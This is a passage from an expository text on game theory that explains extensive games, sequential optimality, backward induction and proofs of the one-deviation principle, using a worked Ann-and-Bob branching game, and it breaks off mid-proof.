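# One-deviation arguments and backward induction: proving that a strategy is rational at every history

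## Extensive games, conditional beliefs and rationality at every history

An extensive game is a mathematical model of a situation in which people move one after another and can react to what has happened so far. Chess is an extensive game, and so is a negotiation in which a seller names a price and a buyer accepts it or walks away. A player's strategy is a rule that fixes a choice for every position in which the player might have to move. To call a strategy rational, one has to justify it at each of these positions, including those that arise only after a surprising move, because a plan can be the best available before the first move and still contain a later choice that the player would not want to carry out.

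Checking a strategy directly takes many comparisons because the number of alternatives multiplies with each decision. A player who faces ten choices between two options has 2^10 = 1,024 strategies, and one who faces twenty has more than a million. A one-deviation argument avoids most of this work by changing the strategy at, or after, one position and comparing the payoffs. A theorem called the one-deviation principle gives conditions under which these comparisons are enough to determine whether the strategy is rational at every history. Theorists use the same kind of comparison to work out what players must believe about one another before they will use backward induction, which is reasoning from the end of a game back to its beginning.

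### Histories and the game tree

Osborne (2004), in *An introduction to game theory*, defines an extensive game by four components: the players, the terminal histories (the complete sequences of moves that can occur), a function that gives the player who moves at each point of each sequence, and the players' preferences. A history is the sequence of moves made so far, whether or not the game has ended. In an entry game, one firm decides whether to enter a market and, if it enters, the firm already there decides whether to fight or cooperate. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, count five histories in this game: the null history (before anyone has moved), Out, In, (In, Fight) and (In, Cooperate).

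A history precedes any history that continues it, and the longer history follows the shorter one. In the entry game, In precedes (In, Fight). Two histories are unrelated if neither continues the other, as with Out and (In, Fight). No play of the game passes through two unrelated histories. Since only one path leads from the null history to any other history, the histories form a tree with the null history as its root. The height of a history is the largest number of moves that can still follow it, so terminal histories have height 0.

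A game has perfect information if at most one player has a real choice at each history and everybody observes each move as it happens. This differs from complete information, which means the players know the rules and one another's preferences.

The branching game is a game of perfect information between Ann and Bob. Ann first chooses L or R, and then Bob moves. After L, he can end the game with b or play a, after which Ann chooses x or y. After R, he can end the game with d or play c, after which Ann chooses v or w.

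| Terminal history | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (L, b) | 2 | 2 |
| (L, a, x) | 4 | 1 |
| (L, a, y) | 1 | 3 |
| (R, d) | 5 | 1 |
| (R, c, v) | 3 | 2 |
| (R, c, w) | 0 | 3 |

Ann moves at the null history, at (L, a) and at (R, c). Bob moves at L and at R. The null history precedes both (L, a) and (R, c), but neither of these precedes the other. Ann will therefore face at most one of these two later decisions, and her choice at one has no effect on what she can get from the other onward.

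### Strategies, including the parts nobody expects to use

A strategy assigns a choice to every history at which the player moves, even to histories that the strategy rules out. Ann has three decisions with two options each, so she has eight strategies. The strategy (R; y; v) means R at the start, y at (L, a) and v at (R, c). It includes the choice y at (L, a) even though Ann never gets there if she starts with R. Bob has four strategies, such as (b; c), which means b after L and c after R.

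Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, point out that a strategy in this sense is more than an ordinary plan of action. They suggest reading the extra instructions as the other players' beliefs about what the player would do after departing from the plan. In the branching game, Bob needs such a belief once he is at L. If he expects x to follow a, then a brings him 1 and he prefers b, which brings him 2. If he expects y, then a brings him 3 and he prefers a. Ann's instruction for (L, a) thus affects Bob's choice at L, and therefore whether L was worth choosing.

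Another reason concerns Ann alone. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2026) observe in *Sequential Games*, the second part of their game theory textbook, that a player can plan in two ways. She can look forward and leave a branch unplanned when she sees that it is not worth entering, or she can work backward from the last decisions, which gives her a choice at every history whether she needs it or not.

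### Conjectures and the chain rule

Ann's best choice depends on what she expects Bob to do. Her conjecture specifies her probabilities for the choices available at each history where somebody else moves. Let p be the probability she gives to a after L, and q the probability she gives to c after R. If she intends to choose x and v, her expected payoff is 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p from L and 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q from R. She prefers R when p + q is below 3/2, so L is better only if she is fairly confident that Bob will give her another move after both L and R. Choosing L is therefore not irrational in itself, since some beliefs support it.

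In general, given a player's strategy and conjecture, each terminal history that follows a history h has a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the moves between h and the end. The player's own moves have probability 1 if the strategy prescribes them and 0 if it does not. The expected payoff from h onward is the sum, over these terminal histories, of probability times payoff. The probabilities of moves before h don't enter the calculation, so the expected payoff is defined even if the strategy would never have led to h.

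A conjecture of this kind treats each history separately. A player can also hold probabilities over the other players' whole strategies and revise them after observing moves, in which case the beliefs at different histories must be consistent with one another. Suppose Bob initially gives probability 0.6 to Ann's strategy (R; x; v), 0.3 to (L; x; v) and 0.1 to (L; y; v). When he sees L, he must drop the first and rescale the rest, which leaves 0.75 for x and 0.25 for y. Choosing a would now give him an expected payoff of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, so he chooses b, which gives him 2.

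The chain rule is the general form of this requirement. If a player's belief at one history gives a later history positive probability, the belief at the later history must be the earlier belief conditioned on reaching it. The rule does not restrict what a player comes to believe after an event he had given probability zero. If Bob was certain of R and then sees L, he cannot condition his old belief on L, so he must form a new one. He may become certain of x or certain of y, and his best choice depends on which. The chain rule then governs how he updates the new belief.

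The form of belief one uses makes little difference when judging strategies. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito prove that if one derives a conjecture from a system of beliefs that obeys the chain rule, the same strategies are weakly sequentially optimal (defined next) under the conjecture as under the system.

### Sequential, weakly sequential and one-step optimality

All of the following definitions take the player's conjecture as given.

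- A strategy is **sequentially optimal** (or sequentially rational) if, from every history onward, no other strategy gives a higher expected payoff.
- It is **weakly sequentially optimal** if the same holds at every history that the strategy itself allows. Histories that it rules out do not count.
- It is **one-step optimal** if at no history does the player gain by changing the single choice made there and then going back to the strategy for the rest of the game.

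A much weaker standard, ex ante optimality, asks only that the strategy be the best one at the null history.

To see how these differ, suppose Ann is certain that Bob will choose b after L and d after R. She then expects 2 from L and 5 from R.

| Ann's strategy | Ex ante optimal | Weakly sequentially optimal | Sequentially optimal | One-step optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (R; x; v) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
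| (R; y; v) | yes | yes | no | no |
| (R; x; w) | yes | no | no | no |
| (L; x; v) | no | no | no | no |

The strategy (R; x; w) is as good as any at the start, because Ann does not expect to reach (R, c). But Bob can still choose c after she chooses R, and then w gives her 0 where v would give 3. Weak sequential optimality therefore rules out (R; x; w). It does not rule out (R; y; v), even though y would lose Ann 3 units at (L, a), because her own choice of R prevents that history from being reached.

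Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito show that a strategy satisfies the weak notion exactly when some sequentially optimal strategy allows the same histories and makes the same choices at them. In the table, (R; x; v) is such a strategy for (R; y; v). An observer who sees only Ann's play, and assumes that she carries out her plans, could never tell the two strategies apart.

The last two columns agree in every row, as the one-deviation principle implies, but the two definitions require different amounts of checking. At the null history, sequential optimality compares Ann's strategy with seven others, four of which differ from it in more than one choice. One-step optimality makes one comparison at each of her three decisions.

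Battigalli (2026), in *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*, regards the step-by-step notion as more basic. A player who knows how she thinks can predict what she would do later and take those choices as given when she decides what to do now. On this view, sequential optimality follows because a player who maximizes expected payoff has preferences that stay consistent over time. In the corresponding calculation, called folding back, the player starts from her last decisions, picks the best option at each given her conjecture, and uses the values of those options to settle the decisions before them. The comparison of 2 + 2p with 5 − 2q was an example of folding back.

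### Backward induction

Folding back serves one player with a fixed conjecture. Backward induction extends the procedure to all the players at once, and the calculation itself supplies the predictions about the others. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, state it as an algorithm:

1. Choose a history at which every available move ends the game.
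2. Find the move that gives the player there the highest payoff, and record it as that player's choice.
3. Delete the moves after this history and attach to it the payoffs, for all players, that the recorded choice leads to.
4. Repeat until only the null history is left.

In the branching game, the algorithm begins at (L, a) and (R, c), which have height 1. Neither history precedes the other, so the algorithm can take them in either order. At (L, a), Ann gets 4 from x and 1 from y, so she chooses x and the algorithm assigns (L, a) the payoffs (4, 1). At (R, c), she chooses v, which gives her 3 instead of 0, and the algorithm assigns (R, c) the payoffs (3, 2).

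Bob's decisions come next. At L, he gets 2 from b and now gets 1 from a, so he chooses b. At R, he gets 1 from d and now gets 2 from c, so he chooses c. Ann then gets 2 from L and 3 from R at her first move, so she chooses R. The resulting strategies are (R; x; v) for Ann and (b; c) for Bob. Play follows R, c, v and ends with payoffs (3, 2).

Ann would like to reach (R, d), which gives her a payoff of 5, but she cannot count on it, because Bob expects v and so does better with c. His reasoning relies on Ann being rational at (R, c), and hers relies on him expecting that. Longer games require more layers of such expectations, which is why common knowledge of rationality (everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that, and so on) plays such a large part in the debate over whether the procedure is justified.

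The algorithm gave a single answer here because the game has no relevant ties. A player choosing between two branches is never indifferent between an outcome in one and an outcome in the other. Bob receives 2 at both (L, b) and (R, c, v), but he never chooses between those outcomes, so this tie is not relevant. Relevant ties can produce several answers. Apt and Simon give the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player claims a whole-number percentage of some good and the other accepts or rejects the claim. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder facing a claim of 100 percent therefore gets nothing either way. The proposer claims 100 if the responder would accept that claim, and 99 if the responder would reject only that claim.

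In every finite game of perfect information, backward induction reaches the root and gives a choice at each history, a result that goes back to Harold Kuhn. Osborne and Rubinstein apply this to chess, with the simplifying rule that a position repeated three times ends the game in a draw. They conclude that either White has a strategy that guarantees a win, or Black has one, or both can guarantee at least a draw.

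### Nash equilibrium and subgame perfect equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could get a higher payoff by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. The payoffs are compared at the null history, before anyone has moved. In Osborne and Rubinstein's entry game, the payoffs, with the entrant's first, are (1, 5) if the entrant stays out, (0, 0) if it enters and the incumbent fights, and (2, 2) if it enters and the incumbent cooperates. Suppose the entrant stays out and the incumbent's strategy is to fight any entry. This is a Nash equilibrium because entering would reduce the entrant's payoff from 1 to 0, and the incumbent already gets its highest payoff. But it depends on a threat that the incumbent would not want to carry out, since after entry it gets 2 from cooperating and 0 from fighting.

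Slantchev (2008), in *Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, explains that a Nash equilibrium can include bad choices at histories off the path of play, meaning those that the equilibrium strategies reach with probability zero. A player's plan at such a history does not affect their expected payoff at the start of the game, so the Nash condition does not constrain it. This problem does not arise when the equilibrium strategies reach every history with positive probability, because a bad choice anywhere would lower the player's expected payoff at the start.

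Reinhard Selten first argued in 1965 that some Nash equilibria are more reasonable than others, and he proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium. The subgame at a history h is the part of the game that begins at h. A combination of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it gives a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Equivalently, each strategy must be sequentially optimal for a player who correctly expects the others to follow theirs. For finite games of perfect information, Apt and Simon prove that backward induction, run with every possible way of breaking ties, generates all the subgame perfect equilibria and nothing else. If there are no relevant ties, there is exactly one.

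The branching game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria. One is the backward induction solution. In the other, Ann's strategy is (R; y; v) and Bob's is (b; c). Ann gets 3. Any strategy that starts with L would give her 2, because Bob answers with b, and replacing v by w would give her 0. Bob gets 2. Switching to d would give him 1, and his choice at L doesn't affect his payoff because Ann plays R. So neither can gain by switching.

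The combination fails at (L, a), where y gives Ann 1 and x would give her 4. It also fails one move earlier, because if Bob correctly expected y, he would choose a at L and get 3 instead of 2. Unlike the threat in the entry game, the bad instruction here does not change the outcome, since both equilibria lead to (R, c, v) with payoffs (3, 2).

Subgame perfection still assumes that each player's conjecture about the others is correct at every history, including those that play never reaches. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito remark that equilibrium theory offers no general justification for this assumption. Sequential optimality requires only that a player's choices be best given that player's beliefs, so a player can satisfy it at every history while being wrong about everyone else.

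## Changing a strategy after one history and checking the rest

If a player's strategy is not optimal at one history, she can replace what it prescribes from that history onward, keep the rest, and check that the new strategy is still optimal wherever the old one was. For example, suppose Ann's strategy in the branching game is (R; y; v), and she expects Bob to play b after L and c after R. The strategy's only fault is y at (L, a), where x would give her 4 instead of 1, so she replaces y with x. Proving that the new strategy is optimal at every history takes some care, mostly for the histories before the change.

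### Three ways to change a strategy

Let s be the candidate strategy and h the history at which it fails. A strategy allows a history if play can reach that history when the player follows the strategy and the other players make suitable choices. Three constructions look alike but serve different purposes.

- A single deviation at h changes the choice that s makes at h and keeps all its other choices, including the later ones.
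- A continuation replacement at h brings in another strategy, r. The new strategy follows r at h and at every history that follows h, and it follows s everywhere else.
- The minimal change that makes s allow h alters only choices at histories that precede h. At those histories the new strategy prescribes the moves that lead to h, and everywhere else it follows s.

The table applies each construction to the strategy (R; y; v), first at the null history and then at (L, a). The single deviation switches to the other move available at that history. The strategy r is (L; x; w).

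| Change to (R; y; v) | At the null history | At (L, a) |
|---|---|---|
| Single deviation | (L; y; v) | (R; x; v) |
| Continuation replacement by (L; x; w) | (L; x; w) | (R; x; v) |
| Minimal change that allows the history | (R; y; v) | (L; y; v) |

At (L, a), the single deviation and the continuation replacement give the same strategy because Ann has no further move. They differ at the null history, where the continuation replacement uses all of r, including the poor choice w at (R, c). A continuation replacement can also be made at a history where somebody else moves. For example, replacing (R; y; v) from L onward, where it is Bob's turn, changes y to x and leaves R and v unchanged.

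Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021), in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games*, compute the expected payoff at a history from complete strategies, by finding the terminal history to which the players' strategies jointly lead. If Ann follows (R; y; v), play never passes through (L, a), so this calculation does not give the value of y there. They therefore make the minimal change, replacing R with L, and evaluate (L; y; v), which gives 1. To test the single deviation to x, they evaluate (L; x; v), which gives 4.

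*Sequential Games* gets the same two numbers without changing the earlier moves, because it uses expected payoffs from a history onward, as the rest of this section does.

### Payoffs after, beside and before the change

Write V(s, h) for the player's expected payoff from h onward if she follows s, given her conjecture. Let t be the continuation replacement that follows r at and after h and follows s elsewhere. Suppose r is optimal at h and at every history that follows h. Then t is optimal at all of those histories and at every other history where s was optimal. To prove this, take any history k and compare it with h.

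If k is h or follows h, then t and r make the same choices from k onward, so V(t, k) = V(r, k). By assumption, no strategy does better at k.

Suppose k and h are unrelated. Then no history that follows k can be h or follow h, since otherwise k and h would both be opening parts of the same sequence of moves, and one would precede the other. So t and s make the same choices from k onward, and V(t, k) = V(s, k). The values other strategies achieve from k are also unchanged, so t is optimal at k if s was.

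Suppose k precedes h. Some of the terminal histories that follow k pass through h and the others avoid it. On a path that avoids h, the strategies t and s make the same choices all the way, so they give the path the same probability. On a path through h they agree until h, and from there t follows r. Let P be the probability that play gets from k to h if the player follows s. It is the same under t, since the two strategies don't part before h. The payoffs therefore satisfy

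V(t, k) = V(s, k) + P × [V(r, h) − V(s, h)].

The term in brackets is the gain at h. It cannot be negative because r is optimal at h, so the replacement never lowers the payoff at an earlier history. If s was already optimal at k, the replacement cannot raise the payoff there either, so the product is zero and t gives the same maximum payoff at k as s did. The proof does not require the players to move one at a time, so it also covers games in which several players choose simultaneously and everybody then observes the choices.

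Suppose Ann assigns probability 0.8 to Bob's strategy (a; c) and 0.2 to (b; c), and replaces her strategy (L; y; v) with (L; x; v). If Bob plays (b; c), both of her strategies give her 2. If he plays (a; c), the old one gives her 1 and the new one 4. Her expected payoff at the start rises from 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. The increase of 2.4 equals the probability of reaching (L, a), 0.8, times the gain of 3 there.

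### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that r is optimal after h as well as at h. A replacement that is optimal only at h can make a later choice worse. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will play b after L, and her strategy is (R; x; v). From L onward she expects 2 whether she plans x or y, so a strategy that prescribes y is optimal at L. If she switches to that strategy from L onward, her full strategy becomes (R; y; v). Her expected payoff is the same at the null history and at L, but at (L, a) she now gets 1 instead of 4.

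The formula for earlier histories also depends on expected utility, because it treats a gain at h as a gain at k multiplied by the probability of reaching h. This can fail under other ways of evaluating risk. For example, a player might rank prospects by their average payoff minus twice the standard deviation. From k she has an even chance of ending with 2 and an even chance of reaching h, where she can choose between 2 and 3. At h she prefers 3. At k, however, she values the plan to take 3 at only 1.5, because its average is 2.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5, while the plan to take 2 gives her 2 for certain. Her best choice at h therefore makes the plan worse at k. This is why Battigalli ties sequential optimality to preferences that stay consistent over time.

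The last assumption concerns beliefs. If a conjecture assigns probabilities to moves at each history separately, the probability of a path from k through h is automatically the probability of reaching h times the probability of what follows. If the player instead has beliefs about whole strategies, this product has to come from the chain rule. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, state that if event E is contained in D and D in C, the probability of E given C is the probability of E given D times the probability of D given C. For the replacement argument, C contains the other players' strategies that allow k, D those that allow h, and E those that lead from h to a particular ending. The rule ensures that the player at k gives what happens after h the same relative probabilities as she would at h. Perea (2002), in *A Note on the One-Deviation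 Property in Extensive Form Games*, identifies the exact condition of this kind that one-deviation arguments need, which he calls updating consistency.

### Histories that need no separate check

The formula also lets us infer optimality at a later history from optimality at an earlier one. Suppose s is optimal at k and leads from k to h with positive probability. If some strategy r did better than s at h, replacing s by r from h onward would raise the payoff at k, contradicting the optimality of s at k. *Sequential Games* proves this by comparing the payoffs at k and dividing by the probability of reaching h, so the argument doesn't apply when that probability is zero.

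A strategy is therefore weakly sequentially optimal if it is optimal at the null history and at every allowed history that the player considered impossible until it occurred. Suppose again that Ann's strategy is (R; x; w) and that she is certain of b after L and d after R. If the strategy is optimal at the null history, it is also optimal at R, because she expects to reach R. She was certain that (R, c) would not occur, so that history needs a separate check, and w is not optimal there.

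A player's beliefs at the same histories determine the rest of the player's beliefs through the chain rule. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021), a paper on how robust predictions in dynamic games are to small changes in the model, describes these histories as the ones at which a player "updates beliefs from scratch".

### Repairing a strategy in the branching game

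Suppose again that Ann's strategy is (R; y; v), and that she is certain Bob will play c after R. She then expects 3 from R followed by v. If p is again the probability she gives to a after L, then L followed by x is worth 2 + 2p to her, and L followed by y is worth p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p.

| Probability of a after L | L, planning y | L, planning x | R, planning v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
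| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 3 |

When p = 0, replacing (R; y; v) from L onward by a strategy that prescribes x gives (R; x; v). The payoff at (L, a) rises from 1 to 4. At L it stays at 2, because Ann does not expect to move again. The histories R and (R, c) are unrelated to L, and their payoffs are still 3. At the null history Ann still chooses R and expects 3, and no strategy that starts with L gives her more than 2. The repaired strategy is therefore optimal at every history.

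With p = 0.4 the repair also raises the payoff of L from 1.6 to 2.8, but R is still optimal because it gives 3. The replacement result guarantees this without any new calculation. The original strategy was optimal at the null history, so no strategy starting with L, including those that continue with x as the repair prescribes, could give more than 3.

### Why local checks run from the end

At p = 0.8, Ann has no profitable single deviation from the original strategy at the null history, because changing R to L while keeping y lowers her expected payoff from 3 to 1.2. She does have one at (L, a), where she should change y to x. That change gives her (R; x; v) and creates a profitable single deviation at the null history, where changing R to L now raises her expected payoff from 3 to 3.6.

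This does not contradict the replacement result, which preserves optimality against all strategies. The original strategy was not optimal at the null history, because (L; x; v) gives 3.6. It passed the local check there only because that check kept the bad choice y fixed, which made L look worse than it was. In this example the problem appears whenever p is above one half. At exactly one half, L and R are equally good after the repair.

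The remedy is to start with the last decisions. A single deviation at h can change payoffs only at h and at histories that precede it. If the player works backward, each change can therefore affect only decisions she has not yet checked. With p = 0.8, Ann first changes y to x at (L, a), then confirms v at (R, c), and finally changes R to L at the null history, where L yields 3.6 and R yields 3. After one pass she has (L; x; v), which is optimal at every history.

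If she works from the beginning, she keeps R, changes y to x and ends up with (R; x; v), which is not optimal. A second pass would catch the error. In a longer game she might need several more passes, because the first is guaranteed to get right only the decisions after which she does not move again.

### Filling in the histories that a strategy rules out

A weakly sequentially optimal strategy can contain bad choices at histories it rules out. Continuation replacement removes all of them without changing what the player does as long as she carries out her plan. This proves the equivalence from the previous section, that every weakly sequentially optimal strategy leads to the same behavior as some sequentially optimal one.

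Let s be weakly sequentially optimal, and let r be any strategy that is optimal at every history under the same beliefs. Battigalli and colleagues define a new strategy that follows s at the histories s allows and r at all the others. Once the player makes a move that s does not prescribe, s rules out every later history, so the histories it rules out form whole branches of the tree. The construction therefore replaces the continuation of s with that of r once, at the start of each of these branches.

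At a history that s rules out, the new strategy follows r from then on and is therefore optimal. At a history that s allows, the player's own choices keep her out of the replaced branches, so her expected payoff is the same as under s. Since s was optimal at that history, the new strategy is too.

For the converse, suppose a strategy makes the same choices as a sequentially optimal strategy at every history both allow. From any such history, the two strategies lead to the same play whatever the other players do, so they have the same expected payoff.

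The tie at p = 0.5 shows that the new strategy need not be r. Ann expects 3 from either first move, as long as she plans x and v. Her strategy (L; x; w) is weakly sequentially optimal because it rules out (R, c), where w would give her 3 less than v. The strategy (R; x; v) is optimal everywhere. If she follows (L; x; w) at the histories it allows and (R; x; v) elsewhere, the resulting strategy is (L; x; v), which keeps her original first move and is also optimal everywhere.

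Battigalli and colleagues use this result to argue that a rational player need only plan in advance for the histories she considers possible, and can plan again if something surprises her. For instance, if Ann is certain of b after L and d after R, she chooses R without considering (R, c). If Bob then plays c, she forms a new belief, looks at her options and takes v. She has behaved as (R; x; v) prescribes, although she never had a complete strategy in mind.

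### Proving that an optimal strategy exists

The construction above assumed that some strategy is optimal at every history. In a finite game, such a strategy exists for any given conjecture. *Sequential Games* proves this by folding back. Every history offers finitely many choices, so at least one is best, and the one-deviation principle implies that the strategy made up of these best choices is sequentially optimal. Continuation replacement gives a proof that does not need the principle and works forward through the game.

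1. Choose a strategy with the highest expected payoff at the null history. There is one, because the player has finitely many strategies.
2. Take the other nonterminal histories in order of length, shortest first.
3. At each history h, find a strategy with the highest expected payoff from h onward, and make the continuation replacement at h.

After each step, the current strategy is optimal at h and at every history already processed. No processed history follows h, because none is longer than h. The strategy remains optimal at those that precede h by the value formula, which requires only that the replacing strategy be optimal at h. It also remains optimal at those unrelated to h, because the replacement changes nothing there. The replacement may make the strategy suboptimal at histories that follow h, but the procedure handles those later. Once it has processed the longest nonterminal histories,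 the strategy is optimal at every history.

For p = 0.8, Ann could begin with (L; x; w), which gives her 3.6 at the null history, the highest payoff available. This strategy is also optimal at L. At R, where she is certain of c, w gives 0 and v gives 3, so she replaces w with v and gets (L; x; v). Her payoff at the null history is still 3.6, because she reaches R with probability zero. The choices at (L, a) and (R, c) are now optimal too.

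Working from the beginning is safe here because each step compares complete continuations, whereas the local check that failed earlier compared single moves and held a bad later choice fixed. But the procedure repeats at every history the large comparison that one-deviation arguments are meant to avoid, so folding back is a better way to find an optimal strategy. When beliefs are about whole strategies, both proofs rely on the chain rule. Battigalli and colleagues note that without it, folding back still produces a one-step optimal strategy, but a sequentially optimal one may not exist.

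Continuation replacement also shows that optimal strategies can be combined. Suppose s and r are both optimal at every history under the same conjecture. Replacing s by r from any history onward, or r by s, gives another strategy that is optimal at every history. By repeating this from the start of the game towards the end, the player can follow either s or r at each history, in any combination. *Sequential Games* reaches the same conclusion by folding back, since the value of a later history doesn't depend on which of several equally good choices the player plans to make there.

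The two strategies must be optimal under the same conjecture, as another game in the textbook shows. A player can stop and receive 2, or continue to a second stage in which she and an opponent simultaneously choose B or S. She gets 3 if both choose B, 1 if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. If she believes the opponent will choose B with probability q, her expected payoff in the second stage is 3q from B and 1 − q from S. If q is below 1/4, her optimal strategy is to stop, and to choose S if she reaches the second stage. If q is above 2/3, it is to continue and choose B. Continuing and then choosing S combines a choice from each strategy, but it gives her at most 1, so stopping is better under every conjecture.

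## Why single deviations are enough in finite games

A player who tests only single deviations might miss a gain that requires changing two choices together. With Ann's strategy (R; y; v) in the branching game, when she thought Bob would probably play a after L, no single change raised her payoff at the null history, but changing both R and y did. The one-deviation principle guarantees that a player won't miss such gains if she tests every history and evaluates each deviation at the history where it occurs.

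### The principle for one player and for an equilibrium

In a finite game, let V(s, h) again be the expected payoff from h onward of a player who has a fixed conjecture and follows s. The principle states that s is sequentially optimal if and only if it is one-step optimal. So if no single deviation at any history h raises her expected payoff from h onward, then no strategy does better than s from any history.

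A sequentially optimal strategy does at least as well as every alternative, including those that deviate at a single history, so it is one-step optimal. The converse needs a proof because one-step optimality rules out gains only from single deviations, and most alternative strategies deviate at more than one history.

*Kuhn's Theorem* (Nebel, Mattmüller and colleagues, 2013) states the principle for equilibrium: a combination of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if no player, at any history where that player moves, can gain by changing only the choice made there while everybody else's strategy stays the same. This follows from applying the single-player principle to each player in turn. *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* (Ray) explains that fixing the other players' strategies leaves each player with an ordinary one-person decision problem. If Bob's strategy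 is (b; c), for example, Ann faces a tree in which L gives her 2 and R leads to a choice between 3 and 0.

Nebel and colleagues add that the principle also holds with chance moves and simultaneous moves. However, it only tests a given set of strategies, and in some games no set of pure strategies passes. In matching pennies, two players simultaneously choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they choose, the loser would have done better by switching. Kuhn's existence result for finite games of perfect information therefore does not extend to games with simultaneous moves, at least in pure strategies.

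### Two changes that pay only together

A player who moves at one history and again at a later one might gain by changing both choices, even if changing only the earlier one brings no gain. In *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015) describe this possibility, which a proof has to exclude.

Suppose, as before, that Ann gives probability 0.8 to a after L and is certain of c after R. The table lists all her alternatives to (R; y; v), with their expected payoffs at the null history.

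| Choices changed | Resulting strategy | Expected payoff at the null history |
|---|---|---|
| None | (R; y; v) | 3 |
| First move | (L; y; v) | 1.2 |
| At (L, a) | (R; x; v) | 3 |
| At (R, c) | (R; y; w) | 0 |
| First move and at (L, a) | (L; x; v) | 3.6 |
| First move and at (R, c) | (L; y; w) | 1.2 |
| At (L, a) and at (R, c) | (R; x; w) | 0 |
| All three | (L; x; w) | 3.6 |

No single change gives her more than 3, but two of the larger changes give her 3.6. The gain from changing only y to x appears only when she evaluates that change at (L, a), where x gives her 4 and y gives her 1.

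This is why the test must cover each history. This reason fits Osborne and Rubinstein's description of solutions for extensive games, in which players consider their plans whenever they have to decide, not only at the beginning.

It also matters why a history has probability zero. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will play d after R, and her strategy is (R; x; w). The bad choice w at (R, c) doesn't lower her expected payoff at the start, and changing her other choices can't give (R, c) positive probability, because she is certain Bob will play d. The bad choice y in the table is at (L, a), which Ann's own first move rules out, so she can give that history positive probability by changing her first move. If she cared only about her expected payoff at the start, she could safely ignore w, but ignoring y would leave that payoff 0.6 lower than it could be. Sequential optimality requires her to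 correct both.

### Proof by undoing the last change

Suppose that s is one-step optimal but not sequentially optimal. Then there is a history h from which some strategy gives a higher expected payoff than s. Let t be such a strategy that differs from s at the fewest histories. Then t differs from s only at h or after it, since choices elsewhere do not affect the payoff from h.

Because the game is finite, there is a changed history m that no other changed history follows. If t has changes on several branches, m can be the last one on any of them. Let t′ be the strategy that restores the choice of s at m and otherwise agrees with t. The strategies t and t′ differ only at m, so the value formula for continuation replacement gives

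V(t, h) − V(t′, h) = P × [V(t, m) − V(t′, m)],

where P is the probability that play gets from h to m when the player follows t.

From m onward, t′ makes the same choices as s, and t makes the same choices as s except at m itself. The term in brackets is therefore the gain from a single deviation at m. Since s is one-step optimal, this gain is not positive, so V(t′, h) ≥ V(t, h) > V(s, h). Thus t′ also does better than s, with one change fewer than t, which contradicts the choice of t as a strategy with the fewest changes among those that do better than s. If t had only one change, t′ would agree with s from h onward, and s would have to do better than itself.

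The proof also shows how to find the mistake in a strategy when we know a better one. We start from the better strategy and restore the original choices one at a time, beginning with the last. If restoring a choice doesn't lower the payoff at h, the player has a shorter deviation that is at least as good. If it does, the single deviation at that point is profitable.

The last row of the table shows both cases. The strategy (L; x; w) changes all three of Ann's choices and gives her 3.6. Restoring v at (R, c) leaves (L; x; v), which has two changes, and the payoff stays at 3.6 because play never reaches (R, c) after L. Restoring y at (L, a) then lowers the payoff to 1.2. She reaches (L, a) with probability 0.8, so this loss of 2.4 means that x is better than y by 3 there. Switching from y to x at (L, a) is therefore a profitable single deviation.

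Nebel and colleagues shorten the search further when the other players' strategies are fixed and there are no chance moves. Any deviation then produces a single path, and changes off that path do not affect the payoff. In their example, player 1 has five decisions and considers changing them all. Given player 2's strategy, the new plan reaches only two of the changed histories, so restoring the other three choices leaves a deviation that is just as profitable. The number of changes that matter cannot exceed the length of the game. With probabilistic conjectures, changes on several branches can matter at once, so this bound no longer applies, but the proof above does not need it.

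Ray arranges the argument differently. Ray assumes that no single deviation pays but some longer one does, then removes the longer deviation's changes one by one, starting with the last. No removal lowers the payoff at the start, so the deviation is still profitable when only its first change is left. That change is a single deviation, which contradicts the assumption.

Both arguments carry a comparison at a later history back to an earlier one. Expected utility guarantees this, through the formula with P. Ray instead assumes a consistency condition: if the player weakly prefers one path to another at the start, she still weakly prefers it at the point where the two paths part. This is slightly too weak, because it allows her to be indifferent later between paths that she ranks strictly at the start. Suppose she can stop and get 2, or continue to a choice between two options that she values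 at 1 and 3 at the start but is indifferent between once she reaches them. No single deviation improves on the plan to stop, and to take the first option if she has to choose, but continuing and taking the second option is better at the start. The proof therefore also needs the condition that indifference at the later point implies indifference at the earlier one, which expected utility satisfies.

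### Proof by induction on height

*Sequential Games* proves the principle in two steps, linked by folding back. Folding back assigns a value W(h) to each history h. At a terminal history, W(h) is the player's payoff. At any other history, the value W(h, a) of an action a is the average of W over the histories that can come next, weighted by the player's conjecture about the others' moves, and W(h) is the highest of these action values. If the player has no real choice at h, her only action is to wait. A strategy is folding-back optimal if its choice at every history h has the value W(h).

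Folding back values an action assuming the player will make her best choices later, while the single-deviation test values it assuming she will follow s. In the example with probability 0.8, folding back gives L the value 3.6, whereas the test applied to (R; y; v) gives it 1.2.

**Step 1. A strategy is one-step optimal if and only if it is folding-back optimal.** Suppose s is one-step optimal. The proof shows that V(s, h) = W(h) at every history, starting with those of height 1. At height 1 every action ends the game, so the two ways of valuing actions agree. Since s chooses the best action, V(s, h) = W(h) at these histories.

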